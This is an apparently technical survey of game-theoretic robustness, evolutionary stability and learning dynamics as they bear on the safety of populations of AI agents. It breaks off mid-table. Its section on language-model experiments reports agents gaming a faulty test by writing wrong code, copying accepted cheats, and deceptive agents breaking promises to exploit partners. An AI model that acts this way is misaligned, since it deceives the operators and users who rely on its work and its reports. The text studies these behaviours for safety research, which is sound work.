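In Halpern's other example, n agents are bargaining. If all of them stay, each receives 2. If any leave, those who leave receive 1 each and those who stay receive nothing. Staying is k-resilient for every k, because no coalition can earn more than 2 each. But it is not even 1-immune, because if one agent leaves, all the others get nothing by staying.

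Both kinds of damage are present here. A single departure harms the others at once, even if none of them reacts. Frequent departures can also make leaving the better choice. If each agent leaves by mistake with probability e, staying earns 2(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ on average and leaving earns 1. With two agents, staying is better as long as e is below 50 per cent. The limit falls to about 7 per cent with ten agents and 0.7 per cent with a hundred. The equilibrium is strict at every size, so testing for trembling-hand perfection does not reveal that it becomes more fragile as agents are added.

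The sanction game is also resilient without being immune. The table follows the equilibrium in which both agents are careful.

| Sanction | Trembling-hand perfect? | Tolerated error rate | Loss to a careful agent whose partner cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | 4 |
| 1.01 | yes | 1% | 4 |
| 1.5 | yes | 50% | 4 |
| 1.9 | yes | 90% | 4 |
| above 2 | yes | any | 4 |

A higher sanction gives agents a stronger reason to remain careful, but it doesn't help an agent whose partner has already failed. The designer could change the last column by paying the fine to the careful partner, who would then receive s instead of nothing. A fine of 4 would make up the whole loss. Any fine above 1 would also make being careful strictly dominant, provided that corner-cutters receive no compensation. But agents would then profit from false alarms against their partners.

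Money can't make up for irreversible harm, however, so where such harm is possible, the designer has to limit what one agent can do, for instance by requiring a second agent to approve any deletion. In mechanism design, Safe Implementation similarly requires outcomes to remain acceptable when a few agents deviate.

Immunity also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because it measures losses relative to the equilibrium payoffs. At s = 1.5, two corner-cutters get 0.5 each. If one unexpectedly becomes careful, the other's payoff rises to 3.5. The bad equilibrium is therefore 1-immune, while the good one is not. A designer has to require a good outcome in addition to immunity.

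Punishment can make faults worse. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) points out that a Nash equilibrium may rely on punishing a deviator regardless of the effect on anyone else, so one faulty device could halt a whole network protocol. The paper proposes a graded version of immunity, in which t deviating players can reduce the others' payoffs by at most r. This is often more realistic than allowing no loss. In the sanction game, the careful equilibrium meets this standard for one faulty agent only if r is at least 4.

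There is a deeper conflict between punishment and immunity. Suppose a group of five agents must withstand one self-interested deviator and two faulty agents, and relies on a punishment that works against all three at once. That leaves two agents to carry it out. But if two agents can punish the other three this way, two faulty agents can do so without provocation, and the equilibrium is not 2-immune. Abraham and colleagues use this argument to show that such punishments cannot exist in small groups.

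### Do robust equilibria exist?

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an ordinary equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist for other values of k and t. For example, the sanction game with s below 1 has no 2-resilient equilibrium, because mutual corner-cutting is its only Nash equilibrium.

A mediator, a trusted party that collects information and advises each player, can make robust equilibria possible. Halpern illustrates this with Byzantine agreement, a classic computing problem. A group of soldiers must all attack or all retreat, following their general's preference if the general is loyal, even though some of them may be traitors. A mediator makes the problem trivial, because the general can tell the mediator which action to take and the mediator can tell everyone else.

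Agents that belong to rival organisations may not have a mediator they all trust. They can sometimes reproduce a mediator's effect by talking among themselves, if the group is large enough relative to the number of deviators. Abraham and colleagues proved limits on when this is possible. The last column gives the smallest group that can handle one self-interested deviator and one faulty agent.

| What the n agents can use | Group size needed | Smallest group for k = 1, t = 1 |
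|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment effective against k + t players | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone* | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography* | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted register of public keys* | n > k + t | 3 |

\* Approximate: a deviator may still gain a small amount, which the designer can make as small as desired.

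These are worst-case limits. Below them, some games have a mediated equilibrium that the agents cannot reproduce, but in other games they still can. The last row also requires someone to keep the register of keys, so the agents must trust whoever keeps it instead of a mediator.

When agents interact indefinitely, it can be impossible to determine whether a robust equilibrium exists. Brenguier studied games in which players care about their average payoff over an endless series of moves. If strategies can use both randomness and memory, no algorithm can determine whether an equilibrium exists in every such game, even for ordinary Nash equilibria with three players. An algorithm can do so if players do not randomise, or if their choices depend only on the current state.

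His example is a file server with two slots for waiting clients. The programmer has two decisions left to make, which gives four possible versions. Three of them let a client jump the queue by reconnecting at the right moment, and none of those three has a 1-resilient equilibrium. In the most promising version, the server checks whether a new connection comes from a client that already holds a slot. The code then prevents the profitable deviation, so the server doesn't need to penalize it.

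## Evolutionary stability: resistance to invasion

A group of agents can become unsafe without any agent changing its behaviour. If agents that cut corners earn more than careful ones, people will run more of them, and the careful ones will gradually disappear. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of change. Its central test is whether a strategy that nearly everyone uses can avoid being displaced by a few newcomers who play differently.

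John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the test in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species usually fight without serious injury. Write W(x, y) for the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy x against one that plays y. As Leimar and McNamara explain in *Game theory in biology* (2023), x* is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if it meets two conditions for every other strategy x:

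- Equilibrium: W(x, x*) ≤ W(x*, x*).
- Tie-breaking: if W(x, x*) = W(x*, x*), then W(x, x) < W(x*, x).

Rare newcomers mostly meet established agents, so whether they spread usually depends on how well they do in those encounters. If they do exactly as well against established agents as established agents do against one another, it depends on the newcomers' occasional encounters with each other.

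In the sanction game at s = 1, both actions earn the same payoff against a careful agent, but cutting corners does better against a corner-cutter, so careful behaviour fails the tie-breaking condition. With any sanction above 1, being careful does strictly better against a careful agent and is therefore an ESS.

The invasion barrier is the largest share of newcomers that an established strategy can withstand. For careful behaviour, it is s − 1. This equals the tolerated error rate because a careful agent loses the same amount whether its partner cuts corners on purpose or by mistake. Newcomers that cut corners only half the time do less damage, and the barrier against them is twice as high.

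When s is between 1 and 2, however, cutting corners is also an ESS, with a barrier of 2 − s. At s = 1.1, corner-cutting takes over a careful population once more than 10 per cent of its agents cut corners, while a corner-cutting population can withstand up to 90 per cent careful newcomers.

### What plays the part of reproduction

In biology, a payoff is the number of surviving offspring. In the general set-up that Weibull (1995) describes in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, players from large populations meet in random pairs, each player is "pre-programmed" to a strategy, and selection changes how common each strategy is. The players do not need to reason. In his foreword to the book, Ken Binmore adds that selection can be fast when successful strategies spread by imitation.

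AI agents have several substitutes for reproduction. Operators copy the prompts and settings of agents that did well. Users switch to products that get results. Developers retrain models on records of successful runs, which makes the behaviour in those records more common. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) likewise treats an agent's payoff as its fitness.

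The relevant payoff is the one that determines which agents get copied, and it may differ from the payoff the designer had in mind. Suppose customers choose coding agents by how quickly they deliver, and the fine for skipped checks reaches the operator months later. Until the fine affects which agents people run, selection works as if s were 0.

### Replicator dynamics

The standard model of selection is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. If xᵢ is the share of agents that use action i, then

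dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[u(i, x) − u(x, x)],

where u(i, x) is the average payoff of action i against the current population and u(x, x) is the average payoff of the whole population. In the sanction game, with a share p of careful agents, this becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(p − (2 − s)).

The share stops changing at p = 0, at p = 1 and, for sanctions between 1 and 2, at p = 2 − s. The last factor changes sign at p = 2 − s, so the unstable mixed equilibrium there separates two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome.

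At s = 1, the share q of corner-cutters grows at the rate q²(1 − q). Growth is very slow at first, because corner-cutters gain an advantage only when they meet each other. They take about ten times as long to reach half the population from 0.1 per cent as from 1 per cent, so a short trial could easily miss the invasion.

### How the tests are ordered

Weibull (2012), in lectures also titled *Evolutionary Game Theory*, explains how the ESS relates to the other tests in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions.

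A strict equilibrium is always an ESS, because every newcomer does worse against the established strategy and no ties arise.

An ESS is always trembling-hand perfect. Suppose some strategy y weakly dominated the ESS x*. Then y would do at least as well as x* against x*, so by the equilibrium condition they would tie. The tie-breaking condition would then require x* to do better than y against y, which contradicts dominance. So no strategy weakly dominates an ESS, which is enough for perfection in two-player games. An ESS is also a proper equilibrium, Myerson's stricter refinement.

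An ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, meaning that the population returns to it after any small enough disturbance. If x* is an ESS, it earns more against any other nearby population x than x earns against itself. The quantity Σ x*ᵢ ln xᵢ, which is largest when x equals x*, changes at the rate u(x*, x) − u(x, x). This rate is positive near x*, so the population moves back towards x*.

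| Equilibrium of the sanction game | Strict | Trembling-hand perfect | ESS | Asymptotically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, s = 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Both careful, s above 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixed, s between 1 and 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Both cut corners, s below 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both cut corners, s = 2 | no | no | no | no |

With two actions, every asymptotically stable state is also an ESS, but with three or more this can fail. Some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, have no ESS. The only equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors is to play each action a third of the time. A newcomer that always plays rock breaks even against that mixture and also against its own kind, so the tie-breaking condition fails.

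### Drift in repeated games

Ties are rare in one-off games but common when the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose there is no sanction, so each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another. A pair then plays four rounds on average. Tit-for-tat is careful in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The table gives the expected total payoff to the strategy in each row.

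| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always careful | Against always cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Always careful | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Always cutting corners | 11 | 20 | 8 |

Corner-cutters can't invade a population that plays tit-for-tat, because they earn 11 and the established agents earn 16. But an agent that is always careful also earns 16. Selection neither favours nor removes it, so its share can rise by chance. Once more than five ninths of the population are always careful, a rare corner-cutter earns more than 16 on average and begins to spread. If nearly everyone has become always careful by then, the corner-cutters take over.

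Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that this problem is general. When everyone uses the same pure strategy, some situations never arise. A variant that behaves differently only in those situations earns exactly as much as the original but may be vulnerable to a newcomer that the original could resist. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly in this way.

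The paths also lead out of bad equilibria. In a population that always cuts corners, a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which cuts corners first and then copies its partner, earns the same 8 as everyone else. A newcomer that is careful for two rounds and then copies its partner loses the first round against a suspicious agent, but both are careful from then on, and the newcomer earns 12. With the payoffs above, the newcomer can invade once about 47 per cent of the population plays the suspicious strategy and the rest always cut corners.

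García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured how often this happens by simulating strategies as small programs that could mutate into programs of any length. Populations cycled between cooperation and defection. With more than 500 agents, over 80 per cent of the moves away from an equilibrium went through a neutral variant. The result does not depend on how sophisticated the strategies are, and García and van Veelen conclude that how new strategies arise matters more. For AI agents, that would include which prompts operators try and which variants developers train.

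The effort of watching a partner makes the problem worse. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit-for-tat has to interpret its partner's last move, while an unconditional cooperator does not. Always being careful therefore has an advantage in a careful population and no longer needs luck to spread. The same effort makes recovery harder, because a suspicious agent now does slightly worse than one that always cuts corners. Van Veelen and Garcia (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, found that with small costs of complexity, always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Occasional checks can partly solve this. In models Han describes, agents that check a partner only now and then, once it has cooperated for long enough, can outcompete tit-for-tat when checking is costly.

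Mistakes can restore stability. If agents sometimes slip, they reach situations where a harmless-looking variant acts differently from the original, and the two no longer earn exactly the same. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Always defecting meets this condition. Ordinary tit-for-tat does not, because after a single slip, two agents using it take turns cutting corners and average 2.5 per round instead of 4. A modified version called "contrite" tit-for-tat does meet the condition. Under it, the agent that slipped accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and both agents then return to being careful.

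This protection weakens as mistakes become rarer. If a slip occurs once in 10,000 rounds, agents that never punish lose very little and can still become common by chance. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin therefore looked for strategies whose invasion barriers stay large even when mistakes are rare. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) goes further and requires resistance to any combination of newcomers at once. This requirement fits the danger here better, because the damage comes from unconditional cooperators and defectors in combination.

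### A model of an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, combine an evolutionary model of competing AI developers with an experiment with human participants. Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moves a company forward one step, while Unsafe moves it one and a half steps and earns it more in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance is a maximum risk r multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe.

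If each company picks one action and sticks to it, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − r) | 68(1 − r) |

Safe development is a strict equilibrium when 59 > 121.6(1 − r), or r > 0.515. Unsafe development is a strict equilibrium when 68(1 − r) > 5.4, or r < 0.921. Between these values both are strict equilibria, and therefore ESSs, as in the sanction game between 1 and 2. Within this range, the share of unsafe newcomers that a safe population can withstand (its invasion barrier) rises with the maximum risk, r, from about 32 per cent at r = 0.6 to about 97 per cent at r = 0.9.

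This result no longer holds if one more strategy is allowed. A company using this strategy chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival. Against a company that is always safe, it gains half a step, keeps the lead and wins. In a five-round race with r = 0.9, its chance of a setback is 18 per cent and its expected payoff is about 87, compared with 55 for each of two safe companies. Once this strategy is available, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels in the experiment. A claim that safe behaviour is an ESS therefore depends on which invading strategies the analyst considered.

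When Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy of starting safe and then copying, it is the only equilibrium at r = 0.9. Companies that all use this strategy develop safely, but an always-safe company does equally well among them. The strategy could therefore unravel the same way tit-for-tat does, although always-safe companies stayed rare in the simulations.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against another participant, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time respectively. The data supported neither of the predictions the researchers had made in advance, that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

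The best predictor was the rival's last move. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers added the analyses behind both findings after their planned tests had failed.

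The experiment gives the evolutionary model limited support. With strong selection, the model predicts almost no unsafe development at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but participants chose it more than half the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make imitation so weak that a company comparing itself with one that earned 50 more would copy it only 62 per cent of the time. Participants also played a single race and could not copy more successful players from other races. The study therefore shows how people respond to a rival but does not test whether selection would make safe or unsafe development more common.

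### Where the test stops

*The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) argues that the ESS resembles the equilibrium refinements developed for rational players, because each tests whether an equilibrium survives a specific kind of disturbance. For an ESS, the disturbance is a small number of newcomers entering one large population.

A small change in every agent is a different disturbance from an invasion by newcomers. Suppose agents choose what fraction of their checks to skip, and an agent that skips x′ while the others skip x earns 3x′x − x′². If nobody skips any checks, an agent that starts skipping earns less than the rest, and the population can withstand newcomers up to a third of its size. But the best response to x is 1.5x, so if a software update makes all agents skip 2 per cent of their checks, each does best to skip 3 per cent, and the fraction skipped keeps rising.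 For such cases, Leimar and McNamara add a separate condition called convergence stability, which requires selection to push a slightly altered population back. An ESS guarantees this when there are finitely many actions, but not when agents can adjust their behaviour by degrees.

In small groups, corner-cutting can spread even when it lowers the corner-cutter's own payoff, because agents copy those who earn more than they do. In a group of n agents with one corner-cutter, that agent earns 5 − s and the careful agents average 4 − 4/(n − 1). The corner-cutter therefore earns more than the others whenever s is below 1 + 4/(n − 1), which is 1.04 in a group of 101 but 1.44 in a group of ten. At s = 1.4 in the group of ten, the corner-cutter would earn more by being careful, but the others may still copy it because it has lowered their average payoff by more than its own.

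Agents may also belong to separate populations, such as coders and reviewers. A new kind of coder then never meets another coder, so the tie-breaking condition doesn't apply and only strict equilibria remain stable.

Finally, the theory assumes that newcomers arrive by chance and meet others at random. Agents that can choose their partners may do better. At s = 1.5, a few careful agents can invade a corner-cutting population if more than one in eight of their encounters are with each other. But an attacker can also tip a careful population by launching enough copies of a corner-cutting agent at once to exceed the barrier, which at s = 1.1 is just over a tenth of all agents.

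## Invasion experiments with populations of language-model agents

The sanction game's payoffs imply an invasion barrier, but whether groups of real language models have anything similar is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it in two ways. Some put a misbehaving agent into a group and watch whether the others copy it. Others measure the payoffs that different types of agent get against one another, then simulate which type would spread if people kept running more of the successful ones.

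### Reward hacking in teams

The largest copying study is about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents across six commercial models. More than 16,000 of the agents ran gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it did not.

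When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
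| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will resist copying cheats.

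In the first team experiment, a third of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents with no other information to act on, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. Honest behaviour was therefore unstable before any cheating appeared in the record. Honest code always failed a test, so agents also had a reason to cheat to get their work accepted. This makes the set-up closer to the sanction game with s below 1 than to a careful equilibrium under attack.

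### Rejected cheats and warnings

Vaid isolated the effect of acceptance by showing agents the same cheat and changing only how it was recorded. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it. This fell to 68 per cent when the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected.

Better detection only partly helped. An AI reviewer that read the code approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a reviewed cheat in the record also cheated. The next agent can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better, but the experiments did not test this.

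Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Seventy per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent respectively, so most of the influence seems not to have passed through the notes.

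Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was accepted in the record, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning. A note in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

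### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and the remaining 191 made their own choices.

On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

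The planted cheater cannot account for most of the early cheating. In that first round, at most six agents in each network could have seen its code, but about 21 of 191 (11 per cent) cheated. A follow-up experiment suggests that some agents cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. With no cheat in view, seeing six such failures raised cheating from zero to 14 per cent. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, even though each network again contained a planted cheater.

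### Simulated selection between types of agent

In the other group of studies, researchers use prompts to create several types of agent, let them play one another, and record the average payoff for each pairing. They then put this payoff table into the replicator dynamics or a similar model of selection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponent's source code before playing. One type of agent maximised its payoff, another did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third used deception where it helped. The simulated population began with equal shares of each. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The plain payoff-maximisers took over from any mixture in this game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma,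 a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) found that messages between agents changed the outcome. They gave copies of Gemma 3 12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona and had them play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 10 per cent chance that each move would flip by mistake. Because the payoffs came from only 15 games per pairing, they resampled the games 2,000 times and checked which populations were stable in each sample.

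Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent of samples, an all-deceptive one in 26 per cent and an all-benevolent one in 21 per cent. With messages, selection favoured benevolent agents, whose population was stable in 70 per cent of samples, and deceptive agents died out. In the published payoffs, benevolent agents earn more than deceptive ones against every type of partner, so no number of deceptive agents could displace them. Their advantage over neutral agents is much smaller, since a benevolent newcomer to a neutral population earns 2.34 per round while the residents earn 2.33. Once benevolent agents have taken over, they earn only 1.90 each, so selection can lower every agent's payoff.

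The deceptive agents did far better in a game about a shared resource, in which four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stops apples growing. When the agents could send messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. Without messages, the figures were 3.76 and 2.14. Deceivers promised to clean and then harvested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can respond to a broken promise by defecting, but here the others could not stop cleaning without losing their own apples. The researchers did not simulate selection for this game, but a type that earns 7.13 would probably spread, since none of the mixed groups they report averaged more than 2.9 per agent.

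Zúñiga Bolívar compared models from different companies in two studies. In the first (2026), four Western models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, following a method devised by Willis and colleagues for earlier models. A simulation then repeatedly copied one of 12 agents, favouring those with higher payoffs, and removed another, until only one type was left. The second study, *Not a Monolith* (2026), repeated this with models from four Chinese companies. A single model translated all their strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

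Each study combined four models with three styles of prompt. The table shows the lowest and highest share of runs in which the aggressive type took over.

| Starting mix (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Expected by chance | Western models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 4, 4, 4, with 10% of moves flipped | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
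| 8, 2, 2, with 10% of moves flipped | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

When agents made no mistakes in their moves, selection worked against aggression almost everywhere, even when aggressive agents started with a two-thirds majority. Mistakes removed most of that protection. With the standard prompt and an equal start, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies won 1 per cent of runs without mistakes and 44 per cent with them. Among the Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max resisted aggression better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 when there were no mistakes. Retranslating a tenth of the strategies with a different model barely changed how often aggression won, but it often reversed the ranking of the cooperative and neutral types.

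Population size may also matter. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a later study by Willis and colleagues, which used hundreds of agents and a different model of cultural change, found that newer language models made outcomes worse.

### Copying, selection and fixed behaviour

In the reward-hacking experiments, agents changed their behavior after reading code they had not written. Successful cheating did not lead the experimenters to run more copies of an agent, and the models' weights stayed fixed. The results therefore show imitation within a task, but not whether cheating agents would become more common over months of deployment.

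The simulations have the opposite limitation, because selection changes how common each type is but not the types themselves. Only the payoff table comes from language models, so a population's stability in this sense is a property of that table. An actual group could behave differently if its agents imitated one another. For example, deceptive agents might teach others to deceive before selection eliminated them.

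*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows how far selection and fixed behaviour can diverge. Five models played 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with all the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling doesn't change the best responses or equilibria, and under the replicator dynamics it changes only how fast the population evolves. But in a finite population whose members imitate higher earners, larger payoffs strengthen selection, and in the paper's simulation they led a strategy of always defecting to take over almost completely.

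For the language models taken together, fewer games looked like unconditional defection as payoffs rose, which was the opposite of the trend in the simulation. GPT and Grok accounted for most of this decline, and individual models differed widely. Han and colleagues do not treat the result as a failed prediction, because the simulation describes selection among rules and the agents in the games were not under selection.

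Their results also raise a problem for the simulations built on payoff tables. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent depending only on the size of the numbers in the prompt. Payoff tables measured in different units might therefore favour different types, even though theory treats the games as identical.

Persona labels also do not reliably describe behaviour. With the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff scale. The benevolent agents in the communication study intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. A win for the "cooperative" type in a simulation may therefore be poor evidence of how much agents will cooperate.

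### Has anyone measured an invasion barrier?

None of these studies directly measures an invasion barrier based on payoffs. In the simulations of company models, aggressive agents start as a third or two thirds of the population, so the simulations do not test whether a small group of newcomers can invade. But their published payoffs allow a rough estimate of the barrier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for a disguised, real-world version of the game, the payoffs were as follows.

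| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.290 | 1.796 |
| Cooperative | 0.985 | 2.574 |

If a share q of the population is aggressive and the rest are cooperative, the two types earn the same when

0.305q = 0.778(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.72. Aggressive newcomers would have to exceed 72 per cent of the population before selection favoured them. The same calculation for all 24 combinations of model and prompt gives no barrier below 70 per cent, and in 17 of them the cooperative type earns more at any share.

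These figures are probably too optimistic because they come from games without mistakes and leave out neutral strategies, which can gradually make a population easier to invade, as they do with tit-for-tat. For Qwen3-Max's standard prompt, the calculation gives a barrier of almost 100 per cent, yet when games included mistakes, its aggressive strategies won more often than chance after starting with a one-third share.

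De Marzo and colleagues come closest to measuring a threshold in a live group. For nine models, they estimated how likely an agent was to choose an opinion given how many others held it. From these estimates, they predicted how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, would tip the group. The predictions closely matched the results when they added such agents. In one example, adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after the 35 had left. For another pair of opinions, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. But this is a threshold for conformity, since no agent earned anything by changing its opinion.

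For reward hacking, Hu and colleagues derive a simpler test. They multiply the number of code examples an agent sees by its chance of adopting a hack when exactly one example contains a hack, then divide by its chance of solving the task when no example does. Rare hacks die out if the result is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. The test can therefore show that a group has no barrier, but it can't measure the size of a barrier that exists.

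A direct measurement of the invasion barrier would start with a group in which safe behaviour is common and more rewarding than the alternative. Researchers would add unsafe agents at, say, 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and let operators or a training process copy agents as they would in deployment. They would need to estimate the barrier separately for different kinds of newcomer and for realistic error rates.

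Repeating the experiment with different sanctions would also show whether payoffs protect the group. In the sanction game, a larger sanction raises the barrier. If it hardly moved the threshold in a real group, the agents would probably be copying the behaviour they saw regardless of its payoff, and a larger sanction would do little to keep unsafe behaviour out.

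## Which equilibria learning algorithms can settle on

In the evolutionary models, a group changes because people run more copies of the agents that earn more. An individual agent can also learn, by tracking what its actions earn and choosing the better ones more often. For one large family of such learning rules, theorists have shown that the equilibria that attract agents starting nearby are the strict ones, apart from some borderline games with exact ties.

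### Learning without regret

Theorists usually judge a learning rule by its regret. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by using the best single action throughout, if everyone else had behaved the same:

Reg(T) = maxₐ Σₙ [u(a, others' play in round n) − u(actual play in round n)].

A rule has no regret if, whatever the others do, the average regret Reg(T)/T ends up at zero or below as T grows.

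The most widely used no-regret rules belong to a family called follow the regularized leader. The leader is the action with the highest total payoff so far. An agent that always played the leader would commit too early and switch abruptly whenever two actions were close. Rules in the family smooth this out. If yₐ is the score of action a, the agent chooses the probabilities xₐ that maximise

Σ xₐyₐ − h(x),

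where the regularizer h is a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. One common choice of h gives the exponential weights algorithm, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(yₐ). After every round, it adds to each action's score the payoff that the action earned or would have earned, multiplied by a learning rate γ.

The no-regret guarantee concerns total payoffs, and players can meet it while playing only strictly dominated actions. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) adapts an example with four actions, A to D. B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C, so B and D are strictly dominated. Suppose two players both choose B in half the rounds and both choose D in the other half. Each earns 2/3 per round. A player who always chose A instead would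 earn 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1/2, and always choosing C would do no better. Neither player therefore has any regret.

Such play requires the two players to switch actions at the same time. Agents that learn separately by these rules can't sustain this coordination, so their round-by-round choices are a better guide than their regret.

### Three steps in the sanction game

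Set the sanction at 1.6, so that both pure equilibria are strict and the mixed equilibrium has each agent careful 40 per cent of the time. If both agents are careful with probability p, Careful earns 4p on average and Cut Corners earns 0.4 + 3p. The difference is p − 0.4, so exponential weights multiplies the odds of being careful by

exp(γ(p − 0.4)).

Suppose γ = 5 and both agents start at p = 0.45. Careful earns 1.80 and Cut Corners earns 1.75. The odds of being careful rise from 0.82 to 0.82 × exp(0.25) = 1.05, so p rises to 0.51. Careful's advantage is now larger, so the next step will be larger too.

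| Probability of being careful | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
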